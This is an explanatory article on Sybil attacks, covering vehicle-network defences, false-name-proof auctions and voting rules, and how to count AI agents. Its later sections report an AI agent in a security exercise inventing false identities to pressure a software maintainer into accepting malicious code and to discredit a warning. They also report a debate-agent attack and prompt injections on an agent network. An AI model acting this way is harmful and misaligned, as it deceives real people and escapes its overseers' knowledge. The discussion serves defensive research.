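# Sybil resistance among AI agents and the position checks of vehicle networks

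## What is a Sybil attack, and what would make two AI agents distinct?

In a Sybil attack, one party presents many identities to a network, market or vote and so gains influence meant for many parties. Common, small-scale examples are a seller reviewing their own goods under invented names and a voter answering an online poll from several internet addresses. The name comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

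Computer scientists have worked on defences against Sybil attacks since the early 2000s, many of them for vehicular ad hoc networks (VANETs), in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange short radio messages directly. Most of the VANET defences rely on the fact that a car is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. AI agents raise the same problem but have no physical body. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the outcome and repeats, and anyone who can run one can usually run a hundred. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for payment controls, reports more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets, where protocols increasingly let agents register without a central operator's permission.

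Suppose a trade platform lets companies' AI agents vote on its rules. One firm registers ten agents, which run on two servers the firm owns and all use the same language model. Seven other firms register one agent each. The platform counts seventeen voters, and the first firm holds ten of the votes.

### Identities and entities

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), the standard analysis, separates entities from identities, which network designers had tended to conflate. An entity is a real participant, a computing element with its own resources. An identity is the representation of a participant that others see, and it persists from one message to the next. A cryptographic public key works well as an identity because only the holder of the matching private key can sign messages under it. But anyone can quickly generate many key pairs. Signatures therefore prove that each of the ten agents'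 votes comes from the holder of a particular key, but not that the ten keys have ten different holders.

The difference matters because many designers rely on multiple participants to make a system safe. The peer-to-peer systems Douceur considered copied a file to several remote sites so that one bad site could not destroy it, or split the file among several sites so that one bad site could not read it. Both precautions fail if the sites are one machine under several names. Newsome, Shi and colleagues (2004), in *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks*, found the same weakness in most of the tasks that small wireless sensors perform as a network. Because the protocols for these tasks count identities rather than devices, one device can enter an average many times, vote repeatedly, or claim several shares of a radio channel that the network divides equally among nodes. It can also spread its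 misconduct over so many names that none of them misbehaves often enough to trigger a penalty.

### Douceur's argument

Douceur asked what a participant can establish about strangers when no central authority identifies them. To favor the defender, he assumed that every message from an honest participant arrives within a bounded time and that nobody can break the cryptography. Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers itself or rely on members it has already accepted to vouch for them.

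Two entities can prove to a third that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone. Douceur describes three such tests, each of a different resource. The tester can ask for replies and accept only those that arrive within a short window, which tests communication capacity. It can send each identity a large block of unique, incompressible data and later ask for random excerpts, which tests storage. It can also test computation by giving each identity a random number y and asking for x and z such that a cryptographic hash of x, y and z strung together ends in n zero bits. This puzzle can be solved only by trial and error, and the work doubles with each extra bit, but checking the answer takes one hash.

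All three tests have the same ceiling. Let r_M be the resources of the weakest participant that the system wants to admit, and r_f those of the attacker. Whatever the test demands, r_M must be enough to pass it once, so the attacker can pass it

g = ⌊r_f / r_M⌋

times over (the brackets mean "rounded down"). If the weakest honest voter on the platform runs its agent on a laptop, and each of the firm's two servers does the work of fifty laptops, the firm can pass as a hundred voters. Its ten are well within reach. The platform could stiffen the test until a server passes only once, but then the laptop owners fail it.

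Even that limit holds only if the tester examines everyone at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can reuse the same resources for any number of identities, one after another. Two servers that can pass a very demanding test for only two identities at once can still pass it for ten identities in ten hours. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for new excerpts of the data for as long as the identity remains a member. However, the test data then fills most of every honest member's disk.

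Letting members vouch for newcomers instead of testing them makes matters worse. If the platform admits any identity that q existing members endorse, an attacker who controls q accepted identities can use them to endorse an unlimited number of new ones. A set F of attacking machines can gain control of q identities if it has at least q machines, or if its pooled resources match those of q + |F| minimal participants. (The extra |F| covers rounding, since each machine may waste up to one identity's worth of resources.) If q is three, the firm's two servers need the combined power of only five laptops.

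Vouching also helps an attacker with a single weak machine if the honest members test newcomers at different times. With twelve honest members and q = 3, the attacker sorts the twelve into four groups and passes each group's test under a different name at a different hour, which gives it four names with three honest sponsors each. In general it gets ⌊|C| / q⌋ names from |C| honest members. The members can prevent this by all testing at once, but then an honest newcomer faces every member's challenge at the same time. Douceur found a way to make this workable for puzzles, in which the newcomer combines all the challenge numbers into one string and solves a single puzzle that answers them all. A challenger can catch an attacker who reuses one solution for several false names by checking whether different names have returned the same string. Storage tests probably allow nothing similar, because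 a disk can hold each bit for only one challenger.

These multipliers reduce a system's safety margin. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of bad identities, and each bad entity can present g identities, it can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of bad entities. For example, a system that tolerates one-third bad identities can tolerate only one bad entity in twelve if each can present four identities.

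Douceur concluded that without a logically central authority Sybil attacks are always possible, unless three conditions hold together:

- all entities have nearly identical resources;
- all entities test all identities simultaneously, in coordination across the whole system;
- where members vouch for newcomers, the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of bad entities in the system.

He judged that no large distributed system could assume or achieve them. Nothing about AI agents makes these conditions easier to meet. An open agent market has to admit participants with very unequal resources, from a hobbyist with a laptop to a tenant of a data centre.

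The authority in Douceur's result can be implicit. Some of the systems he examined identified machines by internet address, and so relied on the body that allocates addresses. Another used keys built into hardware, and so relied on the manufacturer. He warned that a system can lose this implicit authority when somebody changes the underlying system for unrelated reasons. His model also deliberately leaves out direct physical links between participants, on the ground that a physical link already identifies a distinct party at the other end. The proof therefore applies to strangers who know each other only through messages, and does not cover the evidence a receiver gets by measuring the radio wave a message arrived on.

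### Certificates, resources and positions

Researchers on vehicle networks commonly sort Sybil defences into trusted certification, resource testing and position verification, as *Voiceprint* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) does. Newer lists sometimes add another category. *A Novel Approach to Sybil Attack Detection in VANETs* (2026) includes methods that look for false identities by their few connections to the honest part of a social graph, but rates them less effective among cars, whose contacts change too fast.

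Under trusted certification, an authority issues each participant one credential and everybody else ignores participants without one. Douceur's proof points to this solution, the only one that can in principle remove the problem completely. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin sorted 90 papers by approach and found that about half either proposed certification or named the problem and offered no solution. They also noted that Douceur gives no method by which the authority can make sure that nobody collects two credentials. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, then find and cancel stolen credentials afterwards. Certification therefore counts participants at enrolment, when a person or device first registers, and is only as good as the check made there. An authority that asks for an email address will give the firm ten certificates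 for its ten agents, while one that asks for a company registration number and issues one certificate per company will give it one.

The authority must also exist, and AI agents do not yet have a widely trusted issuer of credentials, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026). The technical standards are mature, but no single party has the standing or the funding to run the service.

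Resource testing covers Douceur's challenges and later tests based on them. Newsome and colleagues devised one for radios. A node assigns each of its n neighbours a separate channel, tells them all to transmit at the same time, and listens on a channel picked at random. A device with one radio cannot transmit on two channels at once, so if s of the neighbours are false, the node hits a silent channel with probability s/n. After r rounds, the chance of detecting none of them is ((n − s)/n)^r. With fifteen neighbours, three of them false, that chance is about 11 per cent after ten rounds. The calculation assumes that the attacker has only one ordinary radio, an assumption Newsome and colleagues expected software-defined radios to undermine.

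*A Novel Approach to Sybil Attack Detection in VANETs* describes a recent variant in which each identity must compute a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to run one after another and whose result others can check quickly. The paper reports detection above 97.8 per cent in simulations and argues that an attacker cannot maintain many identities in parallel. The latter claim seems too strong. More processors do not speed up any one calculation, but ten processors can run ten calculations at once, so Douceur's ratio still applies.

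Position verification means checking a claimed location against measurements that the claimant does not control. This exposes false identities because they all appear at exactly the position of the device that produces them. Newsome and colleagues noted that locating a device exactly and securely was an unsolved problem, but confirming that it is somewhere within a region is easier. This easier check is enough to limit the number of false devices if the network also caps how many devices a region may hold. Douceur's point about timing applies here too, because a mobile attacker can pass as one device in one place, then drive on and pass as another. The network therefore has to check positions simultaneously, at least those close enough together for an attacker to travel from one to another between checks.

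Position has an advantage over processing power and storage as a test because even a rich attacker's machines can each be in only one place. The ratio of an attacker's resources to an honest participant's, which defeats other resource tests, is therefore fixed at one per machine. Levine and colleagues point out that watching locations exposes one device with many names, since the names all move together, but doesn't protect against one party with many devices.

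### The vehicle network and its false traffic jam

A car in a VANET carries a radio with a typical range of 100 to 500 metres. Several times a second it broadcasts a beacon, a short message with its position, speed and heading, and the cars within range use one another's beacons to work out what traffic is around them. Roadside units, fixed radio stations beside the road, add information and connect the cars to wider networks. These units are likely to remain sparse because each costs an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 US dollars, according to *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016). Every beacon carries a digital signature and a certificate, which shuts out anyone who only buys a compatible radio. A car that always used the same certificate would be easy to track, so cars sign with pseudonym certificates,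 short-lived credentials that show a message comes from a registered vehicle without showing which one. A car that holds several valid pseudonyms at once can sign as several cars.

The standard example of how a driver might misuse several identities is a false traffic jam. The driver broadcasts beacons as a crowd of stationary cars, other vehicles route around the congestion, and the driver has the road to themselves. This is a natural test case for Sybil defences because a jam is far more convincing when reported by many identities than by one, and the attacker benefits directly. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that drivers who slow down for the false jam may create a real one, so the harm can continue after the false beacons stop. Checking signatures does not help, since every false beacon carries a genuine signature. But the attack is vulnerable to physical checks, because the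 supposed cars claim positions along a stretch of road while all their signals come from one antenna.

### What to count when the participants are programs

A vehicle ordinarily has one radio, one driver and its own sensors. It therefore rarely matters whether one counts radios, vehicles or drivers, and a check that finds one vehicle has also found one party with one view of the road. The firm's ten agents have no comparable unit to count.

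Philosophers and lawyers also find it hard to say what counts as one AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability, imagines an agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself to work on one job, and asks whether the law should count one agent or seventeen. Counting hardware does not settle the question. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that several machines may take turns at a single conversation, so a count by hardware would find many individuals in one chat. Conversely, Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, describes how clusters of AI chips interweave the computations for many chats. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to the memory of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

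On Chalmers's view, the firm's ten agents would count as ten because each has its own memory. That may be right about minds, but it would be an odd reason to give the firm ten votes. A system counts agents for a purpose, and that purpose determines the unit it should count. There are at least four possible units.

The platform may only need different identities. If it wants to know which agent placed an order, or to block one that misbehaves, it can treat ten keys as ten accounts, even if one program holds them all. The number of identities is also the easiest count for an attacker to inflate. The threat model in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a swarm of agent identities that are individually valid, so checking the credentials one by one would reveal nothing wrong.

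If the purpose is to survive a breakdown, the platform needs different hosts, meaning different physical machines. The firm's ten agents run on two machines, five on each, so storing a record with all ten is only as safe as keeping two copies, because a fire or a seized server takes out five at a time. Position checks measure this kind of distinctness, and Newsome and colleagues built it into their definition of a Sybil attack, where the attacker is a device that takes on several identities. If the firm rented eight more servers and put one agent on each machine, no device would have more than one identity, so taken literally the definition would no longer count this as a Sybil attack, even though the firm would still have ten votes.

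Votes, negotiations and markets require agents with different operators. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and decides what it is for, so a firm counts once, however many machines it rents. Reid and colleagues take this view when they propose binding each agent to an accountable human, so that others can recognise when ten endorsements come from one source. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, roughly 17,000 people were behind roughly 1.5 million agents.

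A panel that reviews decisions or checks for errors also needs independent judgements. Multiple reviewers are useful because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model with similar instructions will tend to make the same ones. A standard statistical result is that if the errors of every pair of n reviewers have correlation c, averaging their judgements reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent reviewers would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reviewers are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones. Using separate operators does not ensure independence, because unrelated companies often build on the same model, and in an open market nobody can see how many have done so. Using separate models does not guarantee it either once the agents talk to one another. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive adversary in a debate among agents cut the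 group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

The four counts can move separately, as some variations on the example show.

| Arrangement | Identities | Hosts | Operators | Independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, ten agents, two servers, one model | 10 | 2 | 1 | Probably close to 1 |
| The same firm rents eight more servers | 10 | 10 | 1 | No change |
| The same firm uses five unrelated models on its two servers | 10 | 2 | 1 | More, if the firm's instructions leave them free |
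| Ten firms, one agent each, all on one rented server, one model | 10 | 1 | 10 | Fewer than 10 |

The last row is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply vehicle networks' position checks directly to AI agents. Software often runs on rented space on shared machines, so a check that allowed only one agent per machine would treat ten honest firms sharing a machine as a single attacker. It would also pass the firm that had paid for eight extra servers.

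## What can one operator gain by posing as many agents?

An operator gains from false identities only where the number of participants affects the result. Both the gain and the number of identities needed differ between a review panel, a negotiation and a vote.

### Seats on a review panel

Suppose nine AI reviewers decide by majority whether a piece of code is safe, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If the nine are identical copies that always give the same answer, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

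If one operator holds four of the nine seats and always votes for the wrong answer, the other five must all be right for the group to be right. The probability of that is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

| Seats the operator holds | Majority right if the honest reviewers are independent | Majority right if the honest reviewers are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 80% |
| 1 | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 80% |
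| 3 | 66% | 80% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

With three seats, the operator already makes the panel worse than a single honest reviewer. The right-hand column shows that identical reviewers hold out against a minority better than independent ones do. Identical reviewers never split, so a bloc of four can't get a fifth vote from them. Independent reviewers usually include one or two who are wrong on any given case, and their votes can give the bloc its majority. This is a poor reason to staff a panel with copies, because an input that fools one copy fools them all, and an attacker who finds such an input needs no seats.

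An operator is also more likely to want a particular verdict than a wrong one. Suppose it holds four seats and always votes to approve, and half the submissions deserve approval. The panel then approves nearly all the good submissions but rejects only 33 per cent of the bad ones, so it is right about 66 per cent of the time. Anyone who checked only the panel's decisions on good submissions would find almost nothing wrong. A more patient operator could build an excellent record by voting honestly until a case it cared about came up.

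In most real panels, reviewers' errors are partly correlated. The first section gave the effective number of votes from n reviewers as n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between their errors. If one reviewer's error has variance s², the average of n reviewers has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the average of m independent reviewers has variance s²/m. Setting these variances equal and solving for m gives the formula. Nine reviewers with r = 0.44 amount to about two effective votes. As n grows, the result approaches 1/r, so at the same correlation even a thousand reviewers amount to fewer than 2.3.

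The formula describes how much an average varies, which doesn't directly determine how often a majority is right. Suppose that nine reviewers all share one judgement on 44 per cent of cases and judge independently on the rest. The correlation is 0.44 and the formula gives two effective votes, but the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for two independent reviewers who toss a coin when they disagree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), which examines a panel of nine language models, therefore also simulates how often a majority of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would be right, and compares that with the panel's actual score.

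An operator can get four seats by registering for them if the panel is open to all comers, but not if a convenor picks the members. Reid and colleagues draw a similar line between systems in which one organisation governs every agent and open environments that nobody governs. A convenor may still fill the panel with near-copies, for instance by giving one model nine different instructions. No identity check will catch this, because none of the nine agents has a false identity.

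An attacker may also take over a member that the convenor chose. In *MAD-Spear*, Cui and Du (2025) tested this on groups of language models that debate a question over several rounds before settling on an answer. They compromised one agent in a group of four and made it present its wrong answer as the view of several agents. The group's accuracy fell from 100 to 26.67 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, and from 86.67 to 46.67 per cent on a set of logical fallacies. The damage persisted when they compromised one agent in six. In a simple vote count, one bad member in four could not have caused these drops, but here the other agents changed their answers because they believed most of the group disagreed with them.

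The size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the accuracies are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests very small test sets. The compromised agent ran on the stronger of the two models in the group. Without an attack, the mixed group scored about 56 per cent higher than four copies of the weaker model, so some of the fall may come from losing the best member. Cui and Du also observed that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, relied more on their own first answers and resisted the attack better. Most leading models are now reasoning models.

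The false agents in this experiment had no accounts, keys or machines and existed only in the text of one agent's messages. A platform that checked every participant's hardware would therefore have correctly counted four agents, while the agents themselves counted more. The platform can fix this by labeling each message with its true sender, provided the agents reading it heed the label.

### Bids in a negotiation

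Agents that negotiate for their owners will often want goods that are worth more together than apart, such as an hour of computing time and the data link needed to use it. A combinatorial auction lets them bid for bundles. The classic design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total of bids, then charges each winner the loss that its presence causes the others:

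payment = (the most the others could get without this winner) − (what the others get with it)

When only one good is for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder using one identity can do no better than bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does.

That no longer holds if a bidder can take part twice. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which a rival bids 100 for a pair of goods. A second bidder values the pair at 80 and either good alone at nothing. If it bids honestly, it loses and the rival pays 80. Instead it bids under two names, each offering 80 for a different good. The two bids total 160, so both names win. Without the first name, the others could get 100 (the rival's bid), and with it they get 80 (the second name's bid), so the first name pays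 20. The second name pays 20 by the same reasoning. The bidder therefore pays 40 for a pair it values at 80.

Higher false bids make the pair cheaper still. If each name bids 101, either bid alone beats the rival's. The winning bids from the others total 101 whether or not the first name takes part, so the first name pays nothing, and the same is true of the second. With one extra identity, the operator cuts the seller's revenue from 80 to zero and wins goods that the rival values more.

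False-name bidding can also lose money. Suppose a third bidder offers 95 for the first good alone. The manipulator, who bid 101 for that good under one of its names, now has to pay 95 for a pair worth 80 to it. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) presents a harmful false-name bid alongside a profitable one, and analyses what bidders do when they are unsure of one another's values. According to *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022), many of the guarantees about auctions under false-name attack assume that nobody bids more than a good is worth to them, which rules out the bids of 101.

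A bidder can also profit by abandoning an identity that owes money. In a second example from Conitzer and Yokoo, one bidder offers 100 for two goods together, another offers 40 for the first good, and a third values only the second good, at 20. The third bidder enters under two names and bids 100 for the first good and 60 for the second. It wins both, at prices of 40 and zero, then abandons the name that owes 40 and keeps the good it got for free. Abandoning a name on the internet can mean never opening an email account again or, for a software agent, deleting a key. Requiring every bidder to post a deposit at least as large as the payment it might abandon would deter this.

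An operator can use extra identities to gain information as well as goods. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had a professor's AI agent arrange meetings with students' agents. In one test, an adversary got several students' agents to each ask about the professor's availability on a different weekday, then combined the answers into the professor's weekly calendar. The attack worked in some runs. Each request was ordinary, so an agent that judged them one at a time had little reason to refuse. In another test, a single agent that kept making excuses often got a group meeting postponed, partly because nobody had specified how many members were enough to go ahead. Setting a quorum would help, but an operator with several identities could use them to meet the quorum or keep it from being met.

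### The price of a majority

In a simple vote, the cost of winning is the number of identities needed multiplied by the price of each. The firm from the first section needs eight votes to outvote its seven competitors. If the trade platform charges 20 dollars to register an agent, control of the rules costs 160 dollars. If a favourable rule is worth 50,000 dollars to the firm, the fee would have to exceed 6,250 dollars per agent to make the attack unprofitable, and every honest member would have to pay it too.

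A larger electorate offers limited protection, because the attacker only has to overcome the margin. If 1,000 honest voters split 520 to 480, 41 false votes reverse the result and cost 820 dollars at the same fee. The attacker has to buy some spare votes unless the running count is visible, in which case they can wait until the end and buy exactly enough.

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts, shows how easily one operator can pose as many agents. In January 2026, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read and alter the site's database. The counts of agents and owners in the first section come from Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* and work out to about 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register agents, so a simple loop could have created millions, and it had no way to distinguish an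 AI agent from a person running a script.

These numbers are not evidence that anyone rigged anything. The average does not show how the agents were distributed among owners, and an owner could have many agents for innocent reasons. The count of owners may also be too high, because the site recorded them by email address and by account on the social network X, and one person can have several of each.

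The database also exposed the login token of every agent. An attacker could have posted as the best-known agents on the site without registering any, so a registration fee would not have helped. Tran (2026), in *Lessons from Moltbook*, argues that an operator who can create or take over agents this easily can make a claim appear to have wide independent support. Much of the audience on such a site is other agents, which may act on the apparent consensus. Some posts on Moltbook were prompt injections, written to make the agents that read them follow hidden instructions. Tran reports that researchers traced most of those they saw to a single actor.

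An operator posing as many agents can inflate its own reputation score. Where agents do jobs for one another, members might rank an agent by the work it has done minus the work it has received. An attacker can invent ten customers who all report good work from it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) measures such an attack by the ratio of the work the attacker obtains from the network to the honest work it puts in. The attack is called strongly beneficial if that ratio can grow without limit as the attacker adds identities. An earlier theorem stated that every scoring rule with three reasonable properties was open to such attacks. The paper identifies a gap in the proof, which overlooked real work that the attacker did at the start, but it also proves new impossibility results under somewhat stronger requirements. A rule that discounts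 reports from unknown members resists fake customers better, but it also gives honest newcomers less credit for their work.

### Agents that invent identities themselves

So far the operator has made the decision to cheat, but in July 2026 an agent made it on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running an exercise in which agents had to hack into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

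In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. SC World (2026), a security news site, adds that when an outsider warned the maintainer about the code, the agent used a separate account to discredit the warning. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

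The conditions were unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The case is evidence that a model can come up with the tactic unprompted, but it gives little indication of how often one would in ordinary use.

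It also complicates the idea of an operator. AISI ran the agent and decided what it was for, but didn't request the false identities or know about them until a security alert. A rule that holds operators responsible for their agents would still cover AISI, but one that relies on operators to declare their identities honestly would have failed, because AISI could not have declared identities it didn't know about. The same agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the exercise found and used them. Several agents therefore shared one identity, the reverse of a Sybil attack, and anyone who judged the account by its past behaviour would have been judging a different agent.

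### Can better rules make false names useless?

Each of these gains depends on a rule that gives more to those who appear more often. Economists and computer scientists have therefore looked for false-name-proof rules, under which nobody gains by taking part under several names. Under such a rule, no one would need to find out who is behind each agent.

For auctions, the simplest one is to sell everything as a single lot to the highest bidder, at the price of the second-highest bid. In the example above, the rival would win the pair for 80, and bidding under two names would achieve nothing. The drawback is that this can waste much of the goods' value. If ten bidders each want a different one of ten goods and value it equally, one of them gets all ten, and the auction realises a tenth of the possible value.

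The Minimal Bundle auction, which Yokoo developed in 2003, does somewhat better. It gives the highest bidder only the goods it wants, then moves on to the next-highest bidder whose goods are still free. Each winner pays the highest competing bid for any bundle that overlaps its own. Conitzer and Yokoo give an example with four goods. One bidder offers 100 for goods A and B together, and the competing bids include 70 for B and D together and 50 for A alone. The bidder wins and pays 70, the higher of the two. Had it bid for A and B under separate names, it would have paid 50 for A and 70 for B. Splitting never helps, because a bidder using several names pays the sum of the competing bids instead of only the highest.

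But Yokoo and colleagues proved in 2004 that no false-name-proof auction of bundles can always give the goods to those who value them most. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* cites a later result that, under reasonable conditions, such an auction achieves in the worst case at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, where m is the number of goods. This limit is two-thirds for two goods and one-fifth for nine.

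These are worst cases, and the ordinary VCG auction is sometimes safe. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that a bidder cannot gain from false names if the combined valuation of all the other bidders is submodular, meaning that each additional good adds less value the more goods they already have. The rival in the first example breaks this condition, since one good is worth nothing to it and the second adds 100. But people mostly use bundle auctions for goods that are worth more together, and such goods break the condition.

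Voting rules fare worse. With two options, A and B, the best false-name-proof rule is to choose an option if every vote supports it and otherwise to toss a coin. Extra votes don't help a voter who prefers A. If nobody else votes for B, one vote for A is enough to win. If the others are split, the coin toss happens no matter what this voter does. If all the others vote for B, one vote for A forces a coin toss, and more votes add nothing. But the rule is nearly useless, because 100 votes against one still produce a coin toss. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* shows that rules for more than two options do no better. A rule that treats all options alike and never rewards staying away or casting extra votes can only choose an option at random, or draw two at random and apply the same unanimity test to them.

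This result assumes that extra identities are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, asked what becomes possible if each one costs c, measured as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The best rule still lets a unanimous vote decide. Otherwise, if A has a lead of d votes, A wins with probability

min(1, ½ + c·d)

so no extra vote raises anyone's chances by more than it costs. Take c = 0.05 and the platform's vote. With one agent the firm loses by one vote to seven and has a 20 per cent chance of getting its way. With ten agents it leads by three and has a 65 per cent chance. The gain is 0.45, and nine extra identities cost 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so the firm has no reason to bother. As the number of voters grows, close results become rare, and the rule almost always picks the option that the honest majority prefers.

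Setting c is difficult because the designer has to choose it for the voter with the most at stake and the cheapest identities. If one company would gain $1 million and an identity costs $5, c is 0.000005, and the rule stays partly random until one side leads by 100,000 votes. Wagman and Conitzer were thinking of effort, such as solving a puzzle meant to keep programs out, but a platform for AI agents has to admit programs.

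The rule also fails if several voters share the cost of extra votes, as firms with a common interest could easily agree to do. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that withstands such coalitions. When c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of favouring A, that rule picks the minority's choice at least 40 per cent of the time in very large electorates.

A compromise is to check identities only where it matters. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method in which everyone votes first, and the organiser then asks some of the winning side to identify themselves, one more than the number of votes on the losing side. On the platform the firm leads by ten to seven, so the organiser asks eight of its ten agents for a company registration. The firm has only one registration, so it can answer for only one agent. The organiser removes the seven that don't answer,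 which leaves three votes against seven, then asks four of the new winners, who all answer. The firm gains nothing, and five of the seventeen voters never had to identify themselves. This is much better than a coin toss, but it still needs a credential that each operator can hold only once.

### Rules that tolerate a limited number of false votes

Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) drop the requirement that false names be useless and ask only that they do limited damage. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* treats the status quo as a special option that wins unless enough voters reject it. The goals are safety, which means that false voters cannot impose a change that the honest voters oppose, and liveness, which means that the honest voters can still make a change when the false voters resist it.

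Raising the share of votes needed for a change makes it harder for false voters to force a change through, but easier for them to block one. In one example, three of five voters are honest and two are false. Two of the honest voters want to keep things as they are, and the third wants a change. Under majority rule, the two false voters side with the third and the change passes by three to two, against the wishes of most honest voters. Requiring more than 90 per cent would prevent this, but the two false voters could then block every change.

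The right threshold depends on the share of false voters, s. For a change to be safe, it must have the support of more than half the honest voters even if every false voter backs it, so it needs more than

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of the vote. With 20 per cent false voters, that is 60 per cent. For the honest voters to be able to reach this threshold on their own, 1 − s must be greater than (1 + s)/2, which means s must be less than one-third. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports the same limit of one-third from earlier work in which all honest voters take part.

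In practice, many honest voters abstain, while an attacker will use every vote it has. If a fifth of the registered voters are false and half of the honest ones abstain, a third of the votes cast are false. Meir and colleagues analyse a rule that adds a fixed proportion of imaginary votes for the status quo, and prove that no rule can do better if any set of honest voters might abstain. They get better results when absent voters delegate their votes to the participant whose views are closest to theirs.

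Under these rules, a group can no longer act on a narrow majority. If 20 of 100 voters are false, a change they oppose needs the support of 61 of the 80 honest voters. This may be acceptable for amending a platform's rules. It is more dangerous for an oversight panel deciding whether to stop a running system, because the system keeps running unless the panel votes to stop it, which favors an attacker who wants it to continue.

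The rules also need an upper limit on s, which cannot be worked out from the votes themselves. On the trade platform, nine of the seventeen votes are surplus copies of the firm's one legitimate vote, so s is 53 per cent and no threshold gives both safety and liveness. If the platform could limit each machine to one agent, the firm's two servers would give it two votes, and only one of the nine remaining votes would be surplus. The threshold would then be six votes. The honest voters could reach it without the surplus vote, and any six votes would include most of the honest voters. A check on machines could therefore be useful even if it missed some false identities, at least until the firm rented more servers.

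## How do vehicles detect one radio posing as several cars?

A car that receives a beacon can also measure its received signal strength (RSSI), the power at which the signal arrives. A dishonest sender can put any name and position in the beacon, but the signal's strength depends on the transmitter's power and the path between the two antennas. If one radio broadcasts as five cars, all five sets of beacons take the same path.

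Researchers have used three main methods to detect one radio posing as several cars. The first estimates where a signal came from and checks that against the claimed position. The second compares the strength of each identity's signal at several receivers. The third compares how each identity's signal strength changes over time at a single receiver.

Receivers report RSSI in dBm, a logarithmic scale. An increase of 3 decibels (dB) doubles the power, and an increase of 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

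### Estimating the sender's position

Radio signals weaken with distance. A common model of this is

P_T − P_R = L + 10γ log₁₀(d / d₀)

where P_T is the power sent, P_R is the power received and d is the distance. L is the loss at a short reference distance d₀, and γ describes how quickly the signal fades in those surroundings (it is 2 in empty space). A receiver that knows the other values can solve for d.

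A sender can fool a single receiver about its distance by changing its transmit power, P_T. With γ = 2, a car 50 metres away can appear 100 metres away if it cuts its power by 6 dB. But the same cut doubles its apparent distance from every other receiver, and usually no single position fits all those distances.

Xiao, Yu and Gao (2006), in *Detection and localization of sybil nodes in VANETs*, therefore combined readings from several vehicles. A car claims a position in its beacon, nearby witnesses report how strongly they heard it, and a verifier looks for the position p that best explains the k reports. Garip, Kim and colleagues, in *INTERLOC*, give the quantity that the verifier minimises:

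E(p) = (1/k) Σ (Sᵢ − Mᵢ(p))²

Here Sᵢ is the signal strength that witness i reports, and Mᵢ(p) is the strength the model predicts for a sender at position p. If the best-fitting position is far from the claimed one, the verifier suspects a false identity.

The witnesses may also be false identities that cover for one another. Yao and colleagues describe a solution in which roadside units certify the positions of passing cars, and only certified cars from the oncoming traffic can be witnesses. A witness then has to be a real vehicle that drove past a roadside unit. This doesn't work on one-way roads or in sparse traffic, and *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* (2020) adds that nobody can check the verifier's own behaviour.

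Yu, Xu and Xiao (2013), in *Detecting Sybil attacks in VANETs*, made the calculation less sensitive to lies by using random sample consensus, which fits answers to small random subsets of the data and keeps the one that most of the remaining data supports. They still found drawbacks in relying on neighbours' reports, so they added a separate system that checks where a vehicle has come from.

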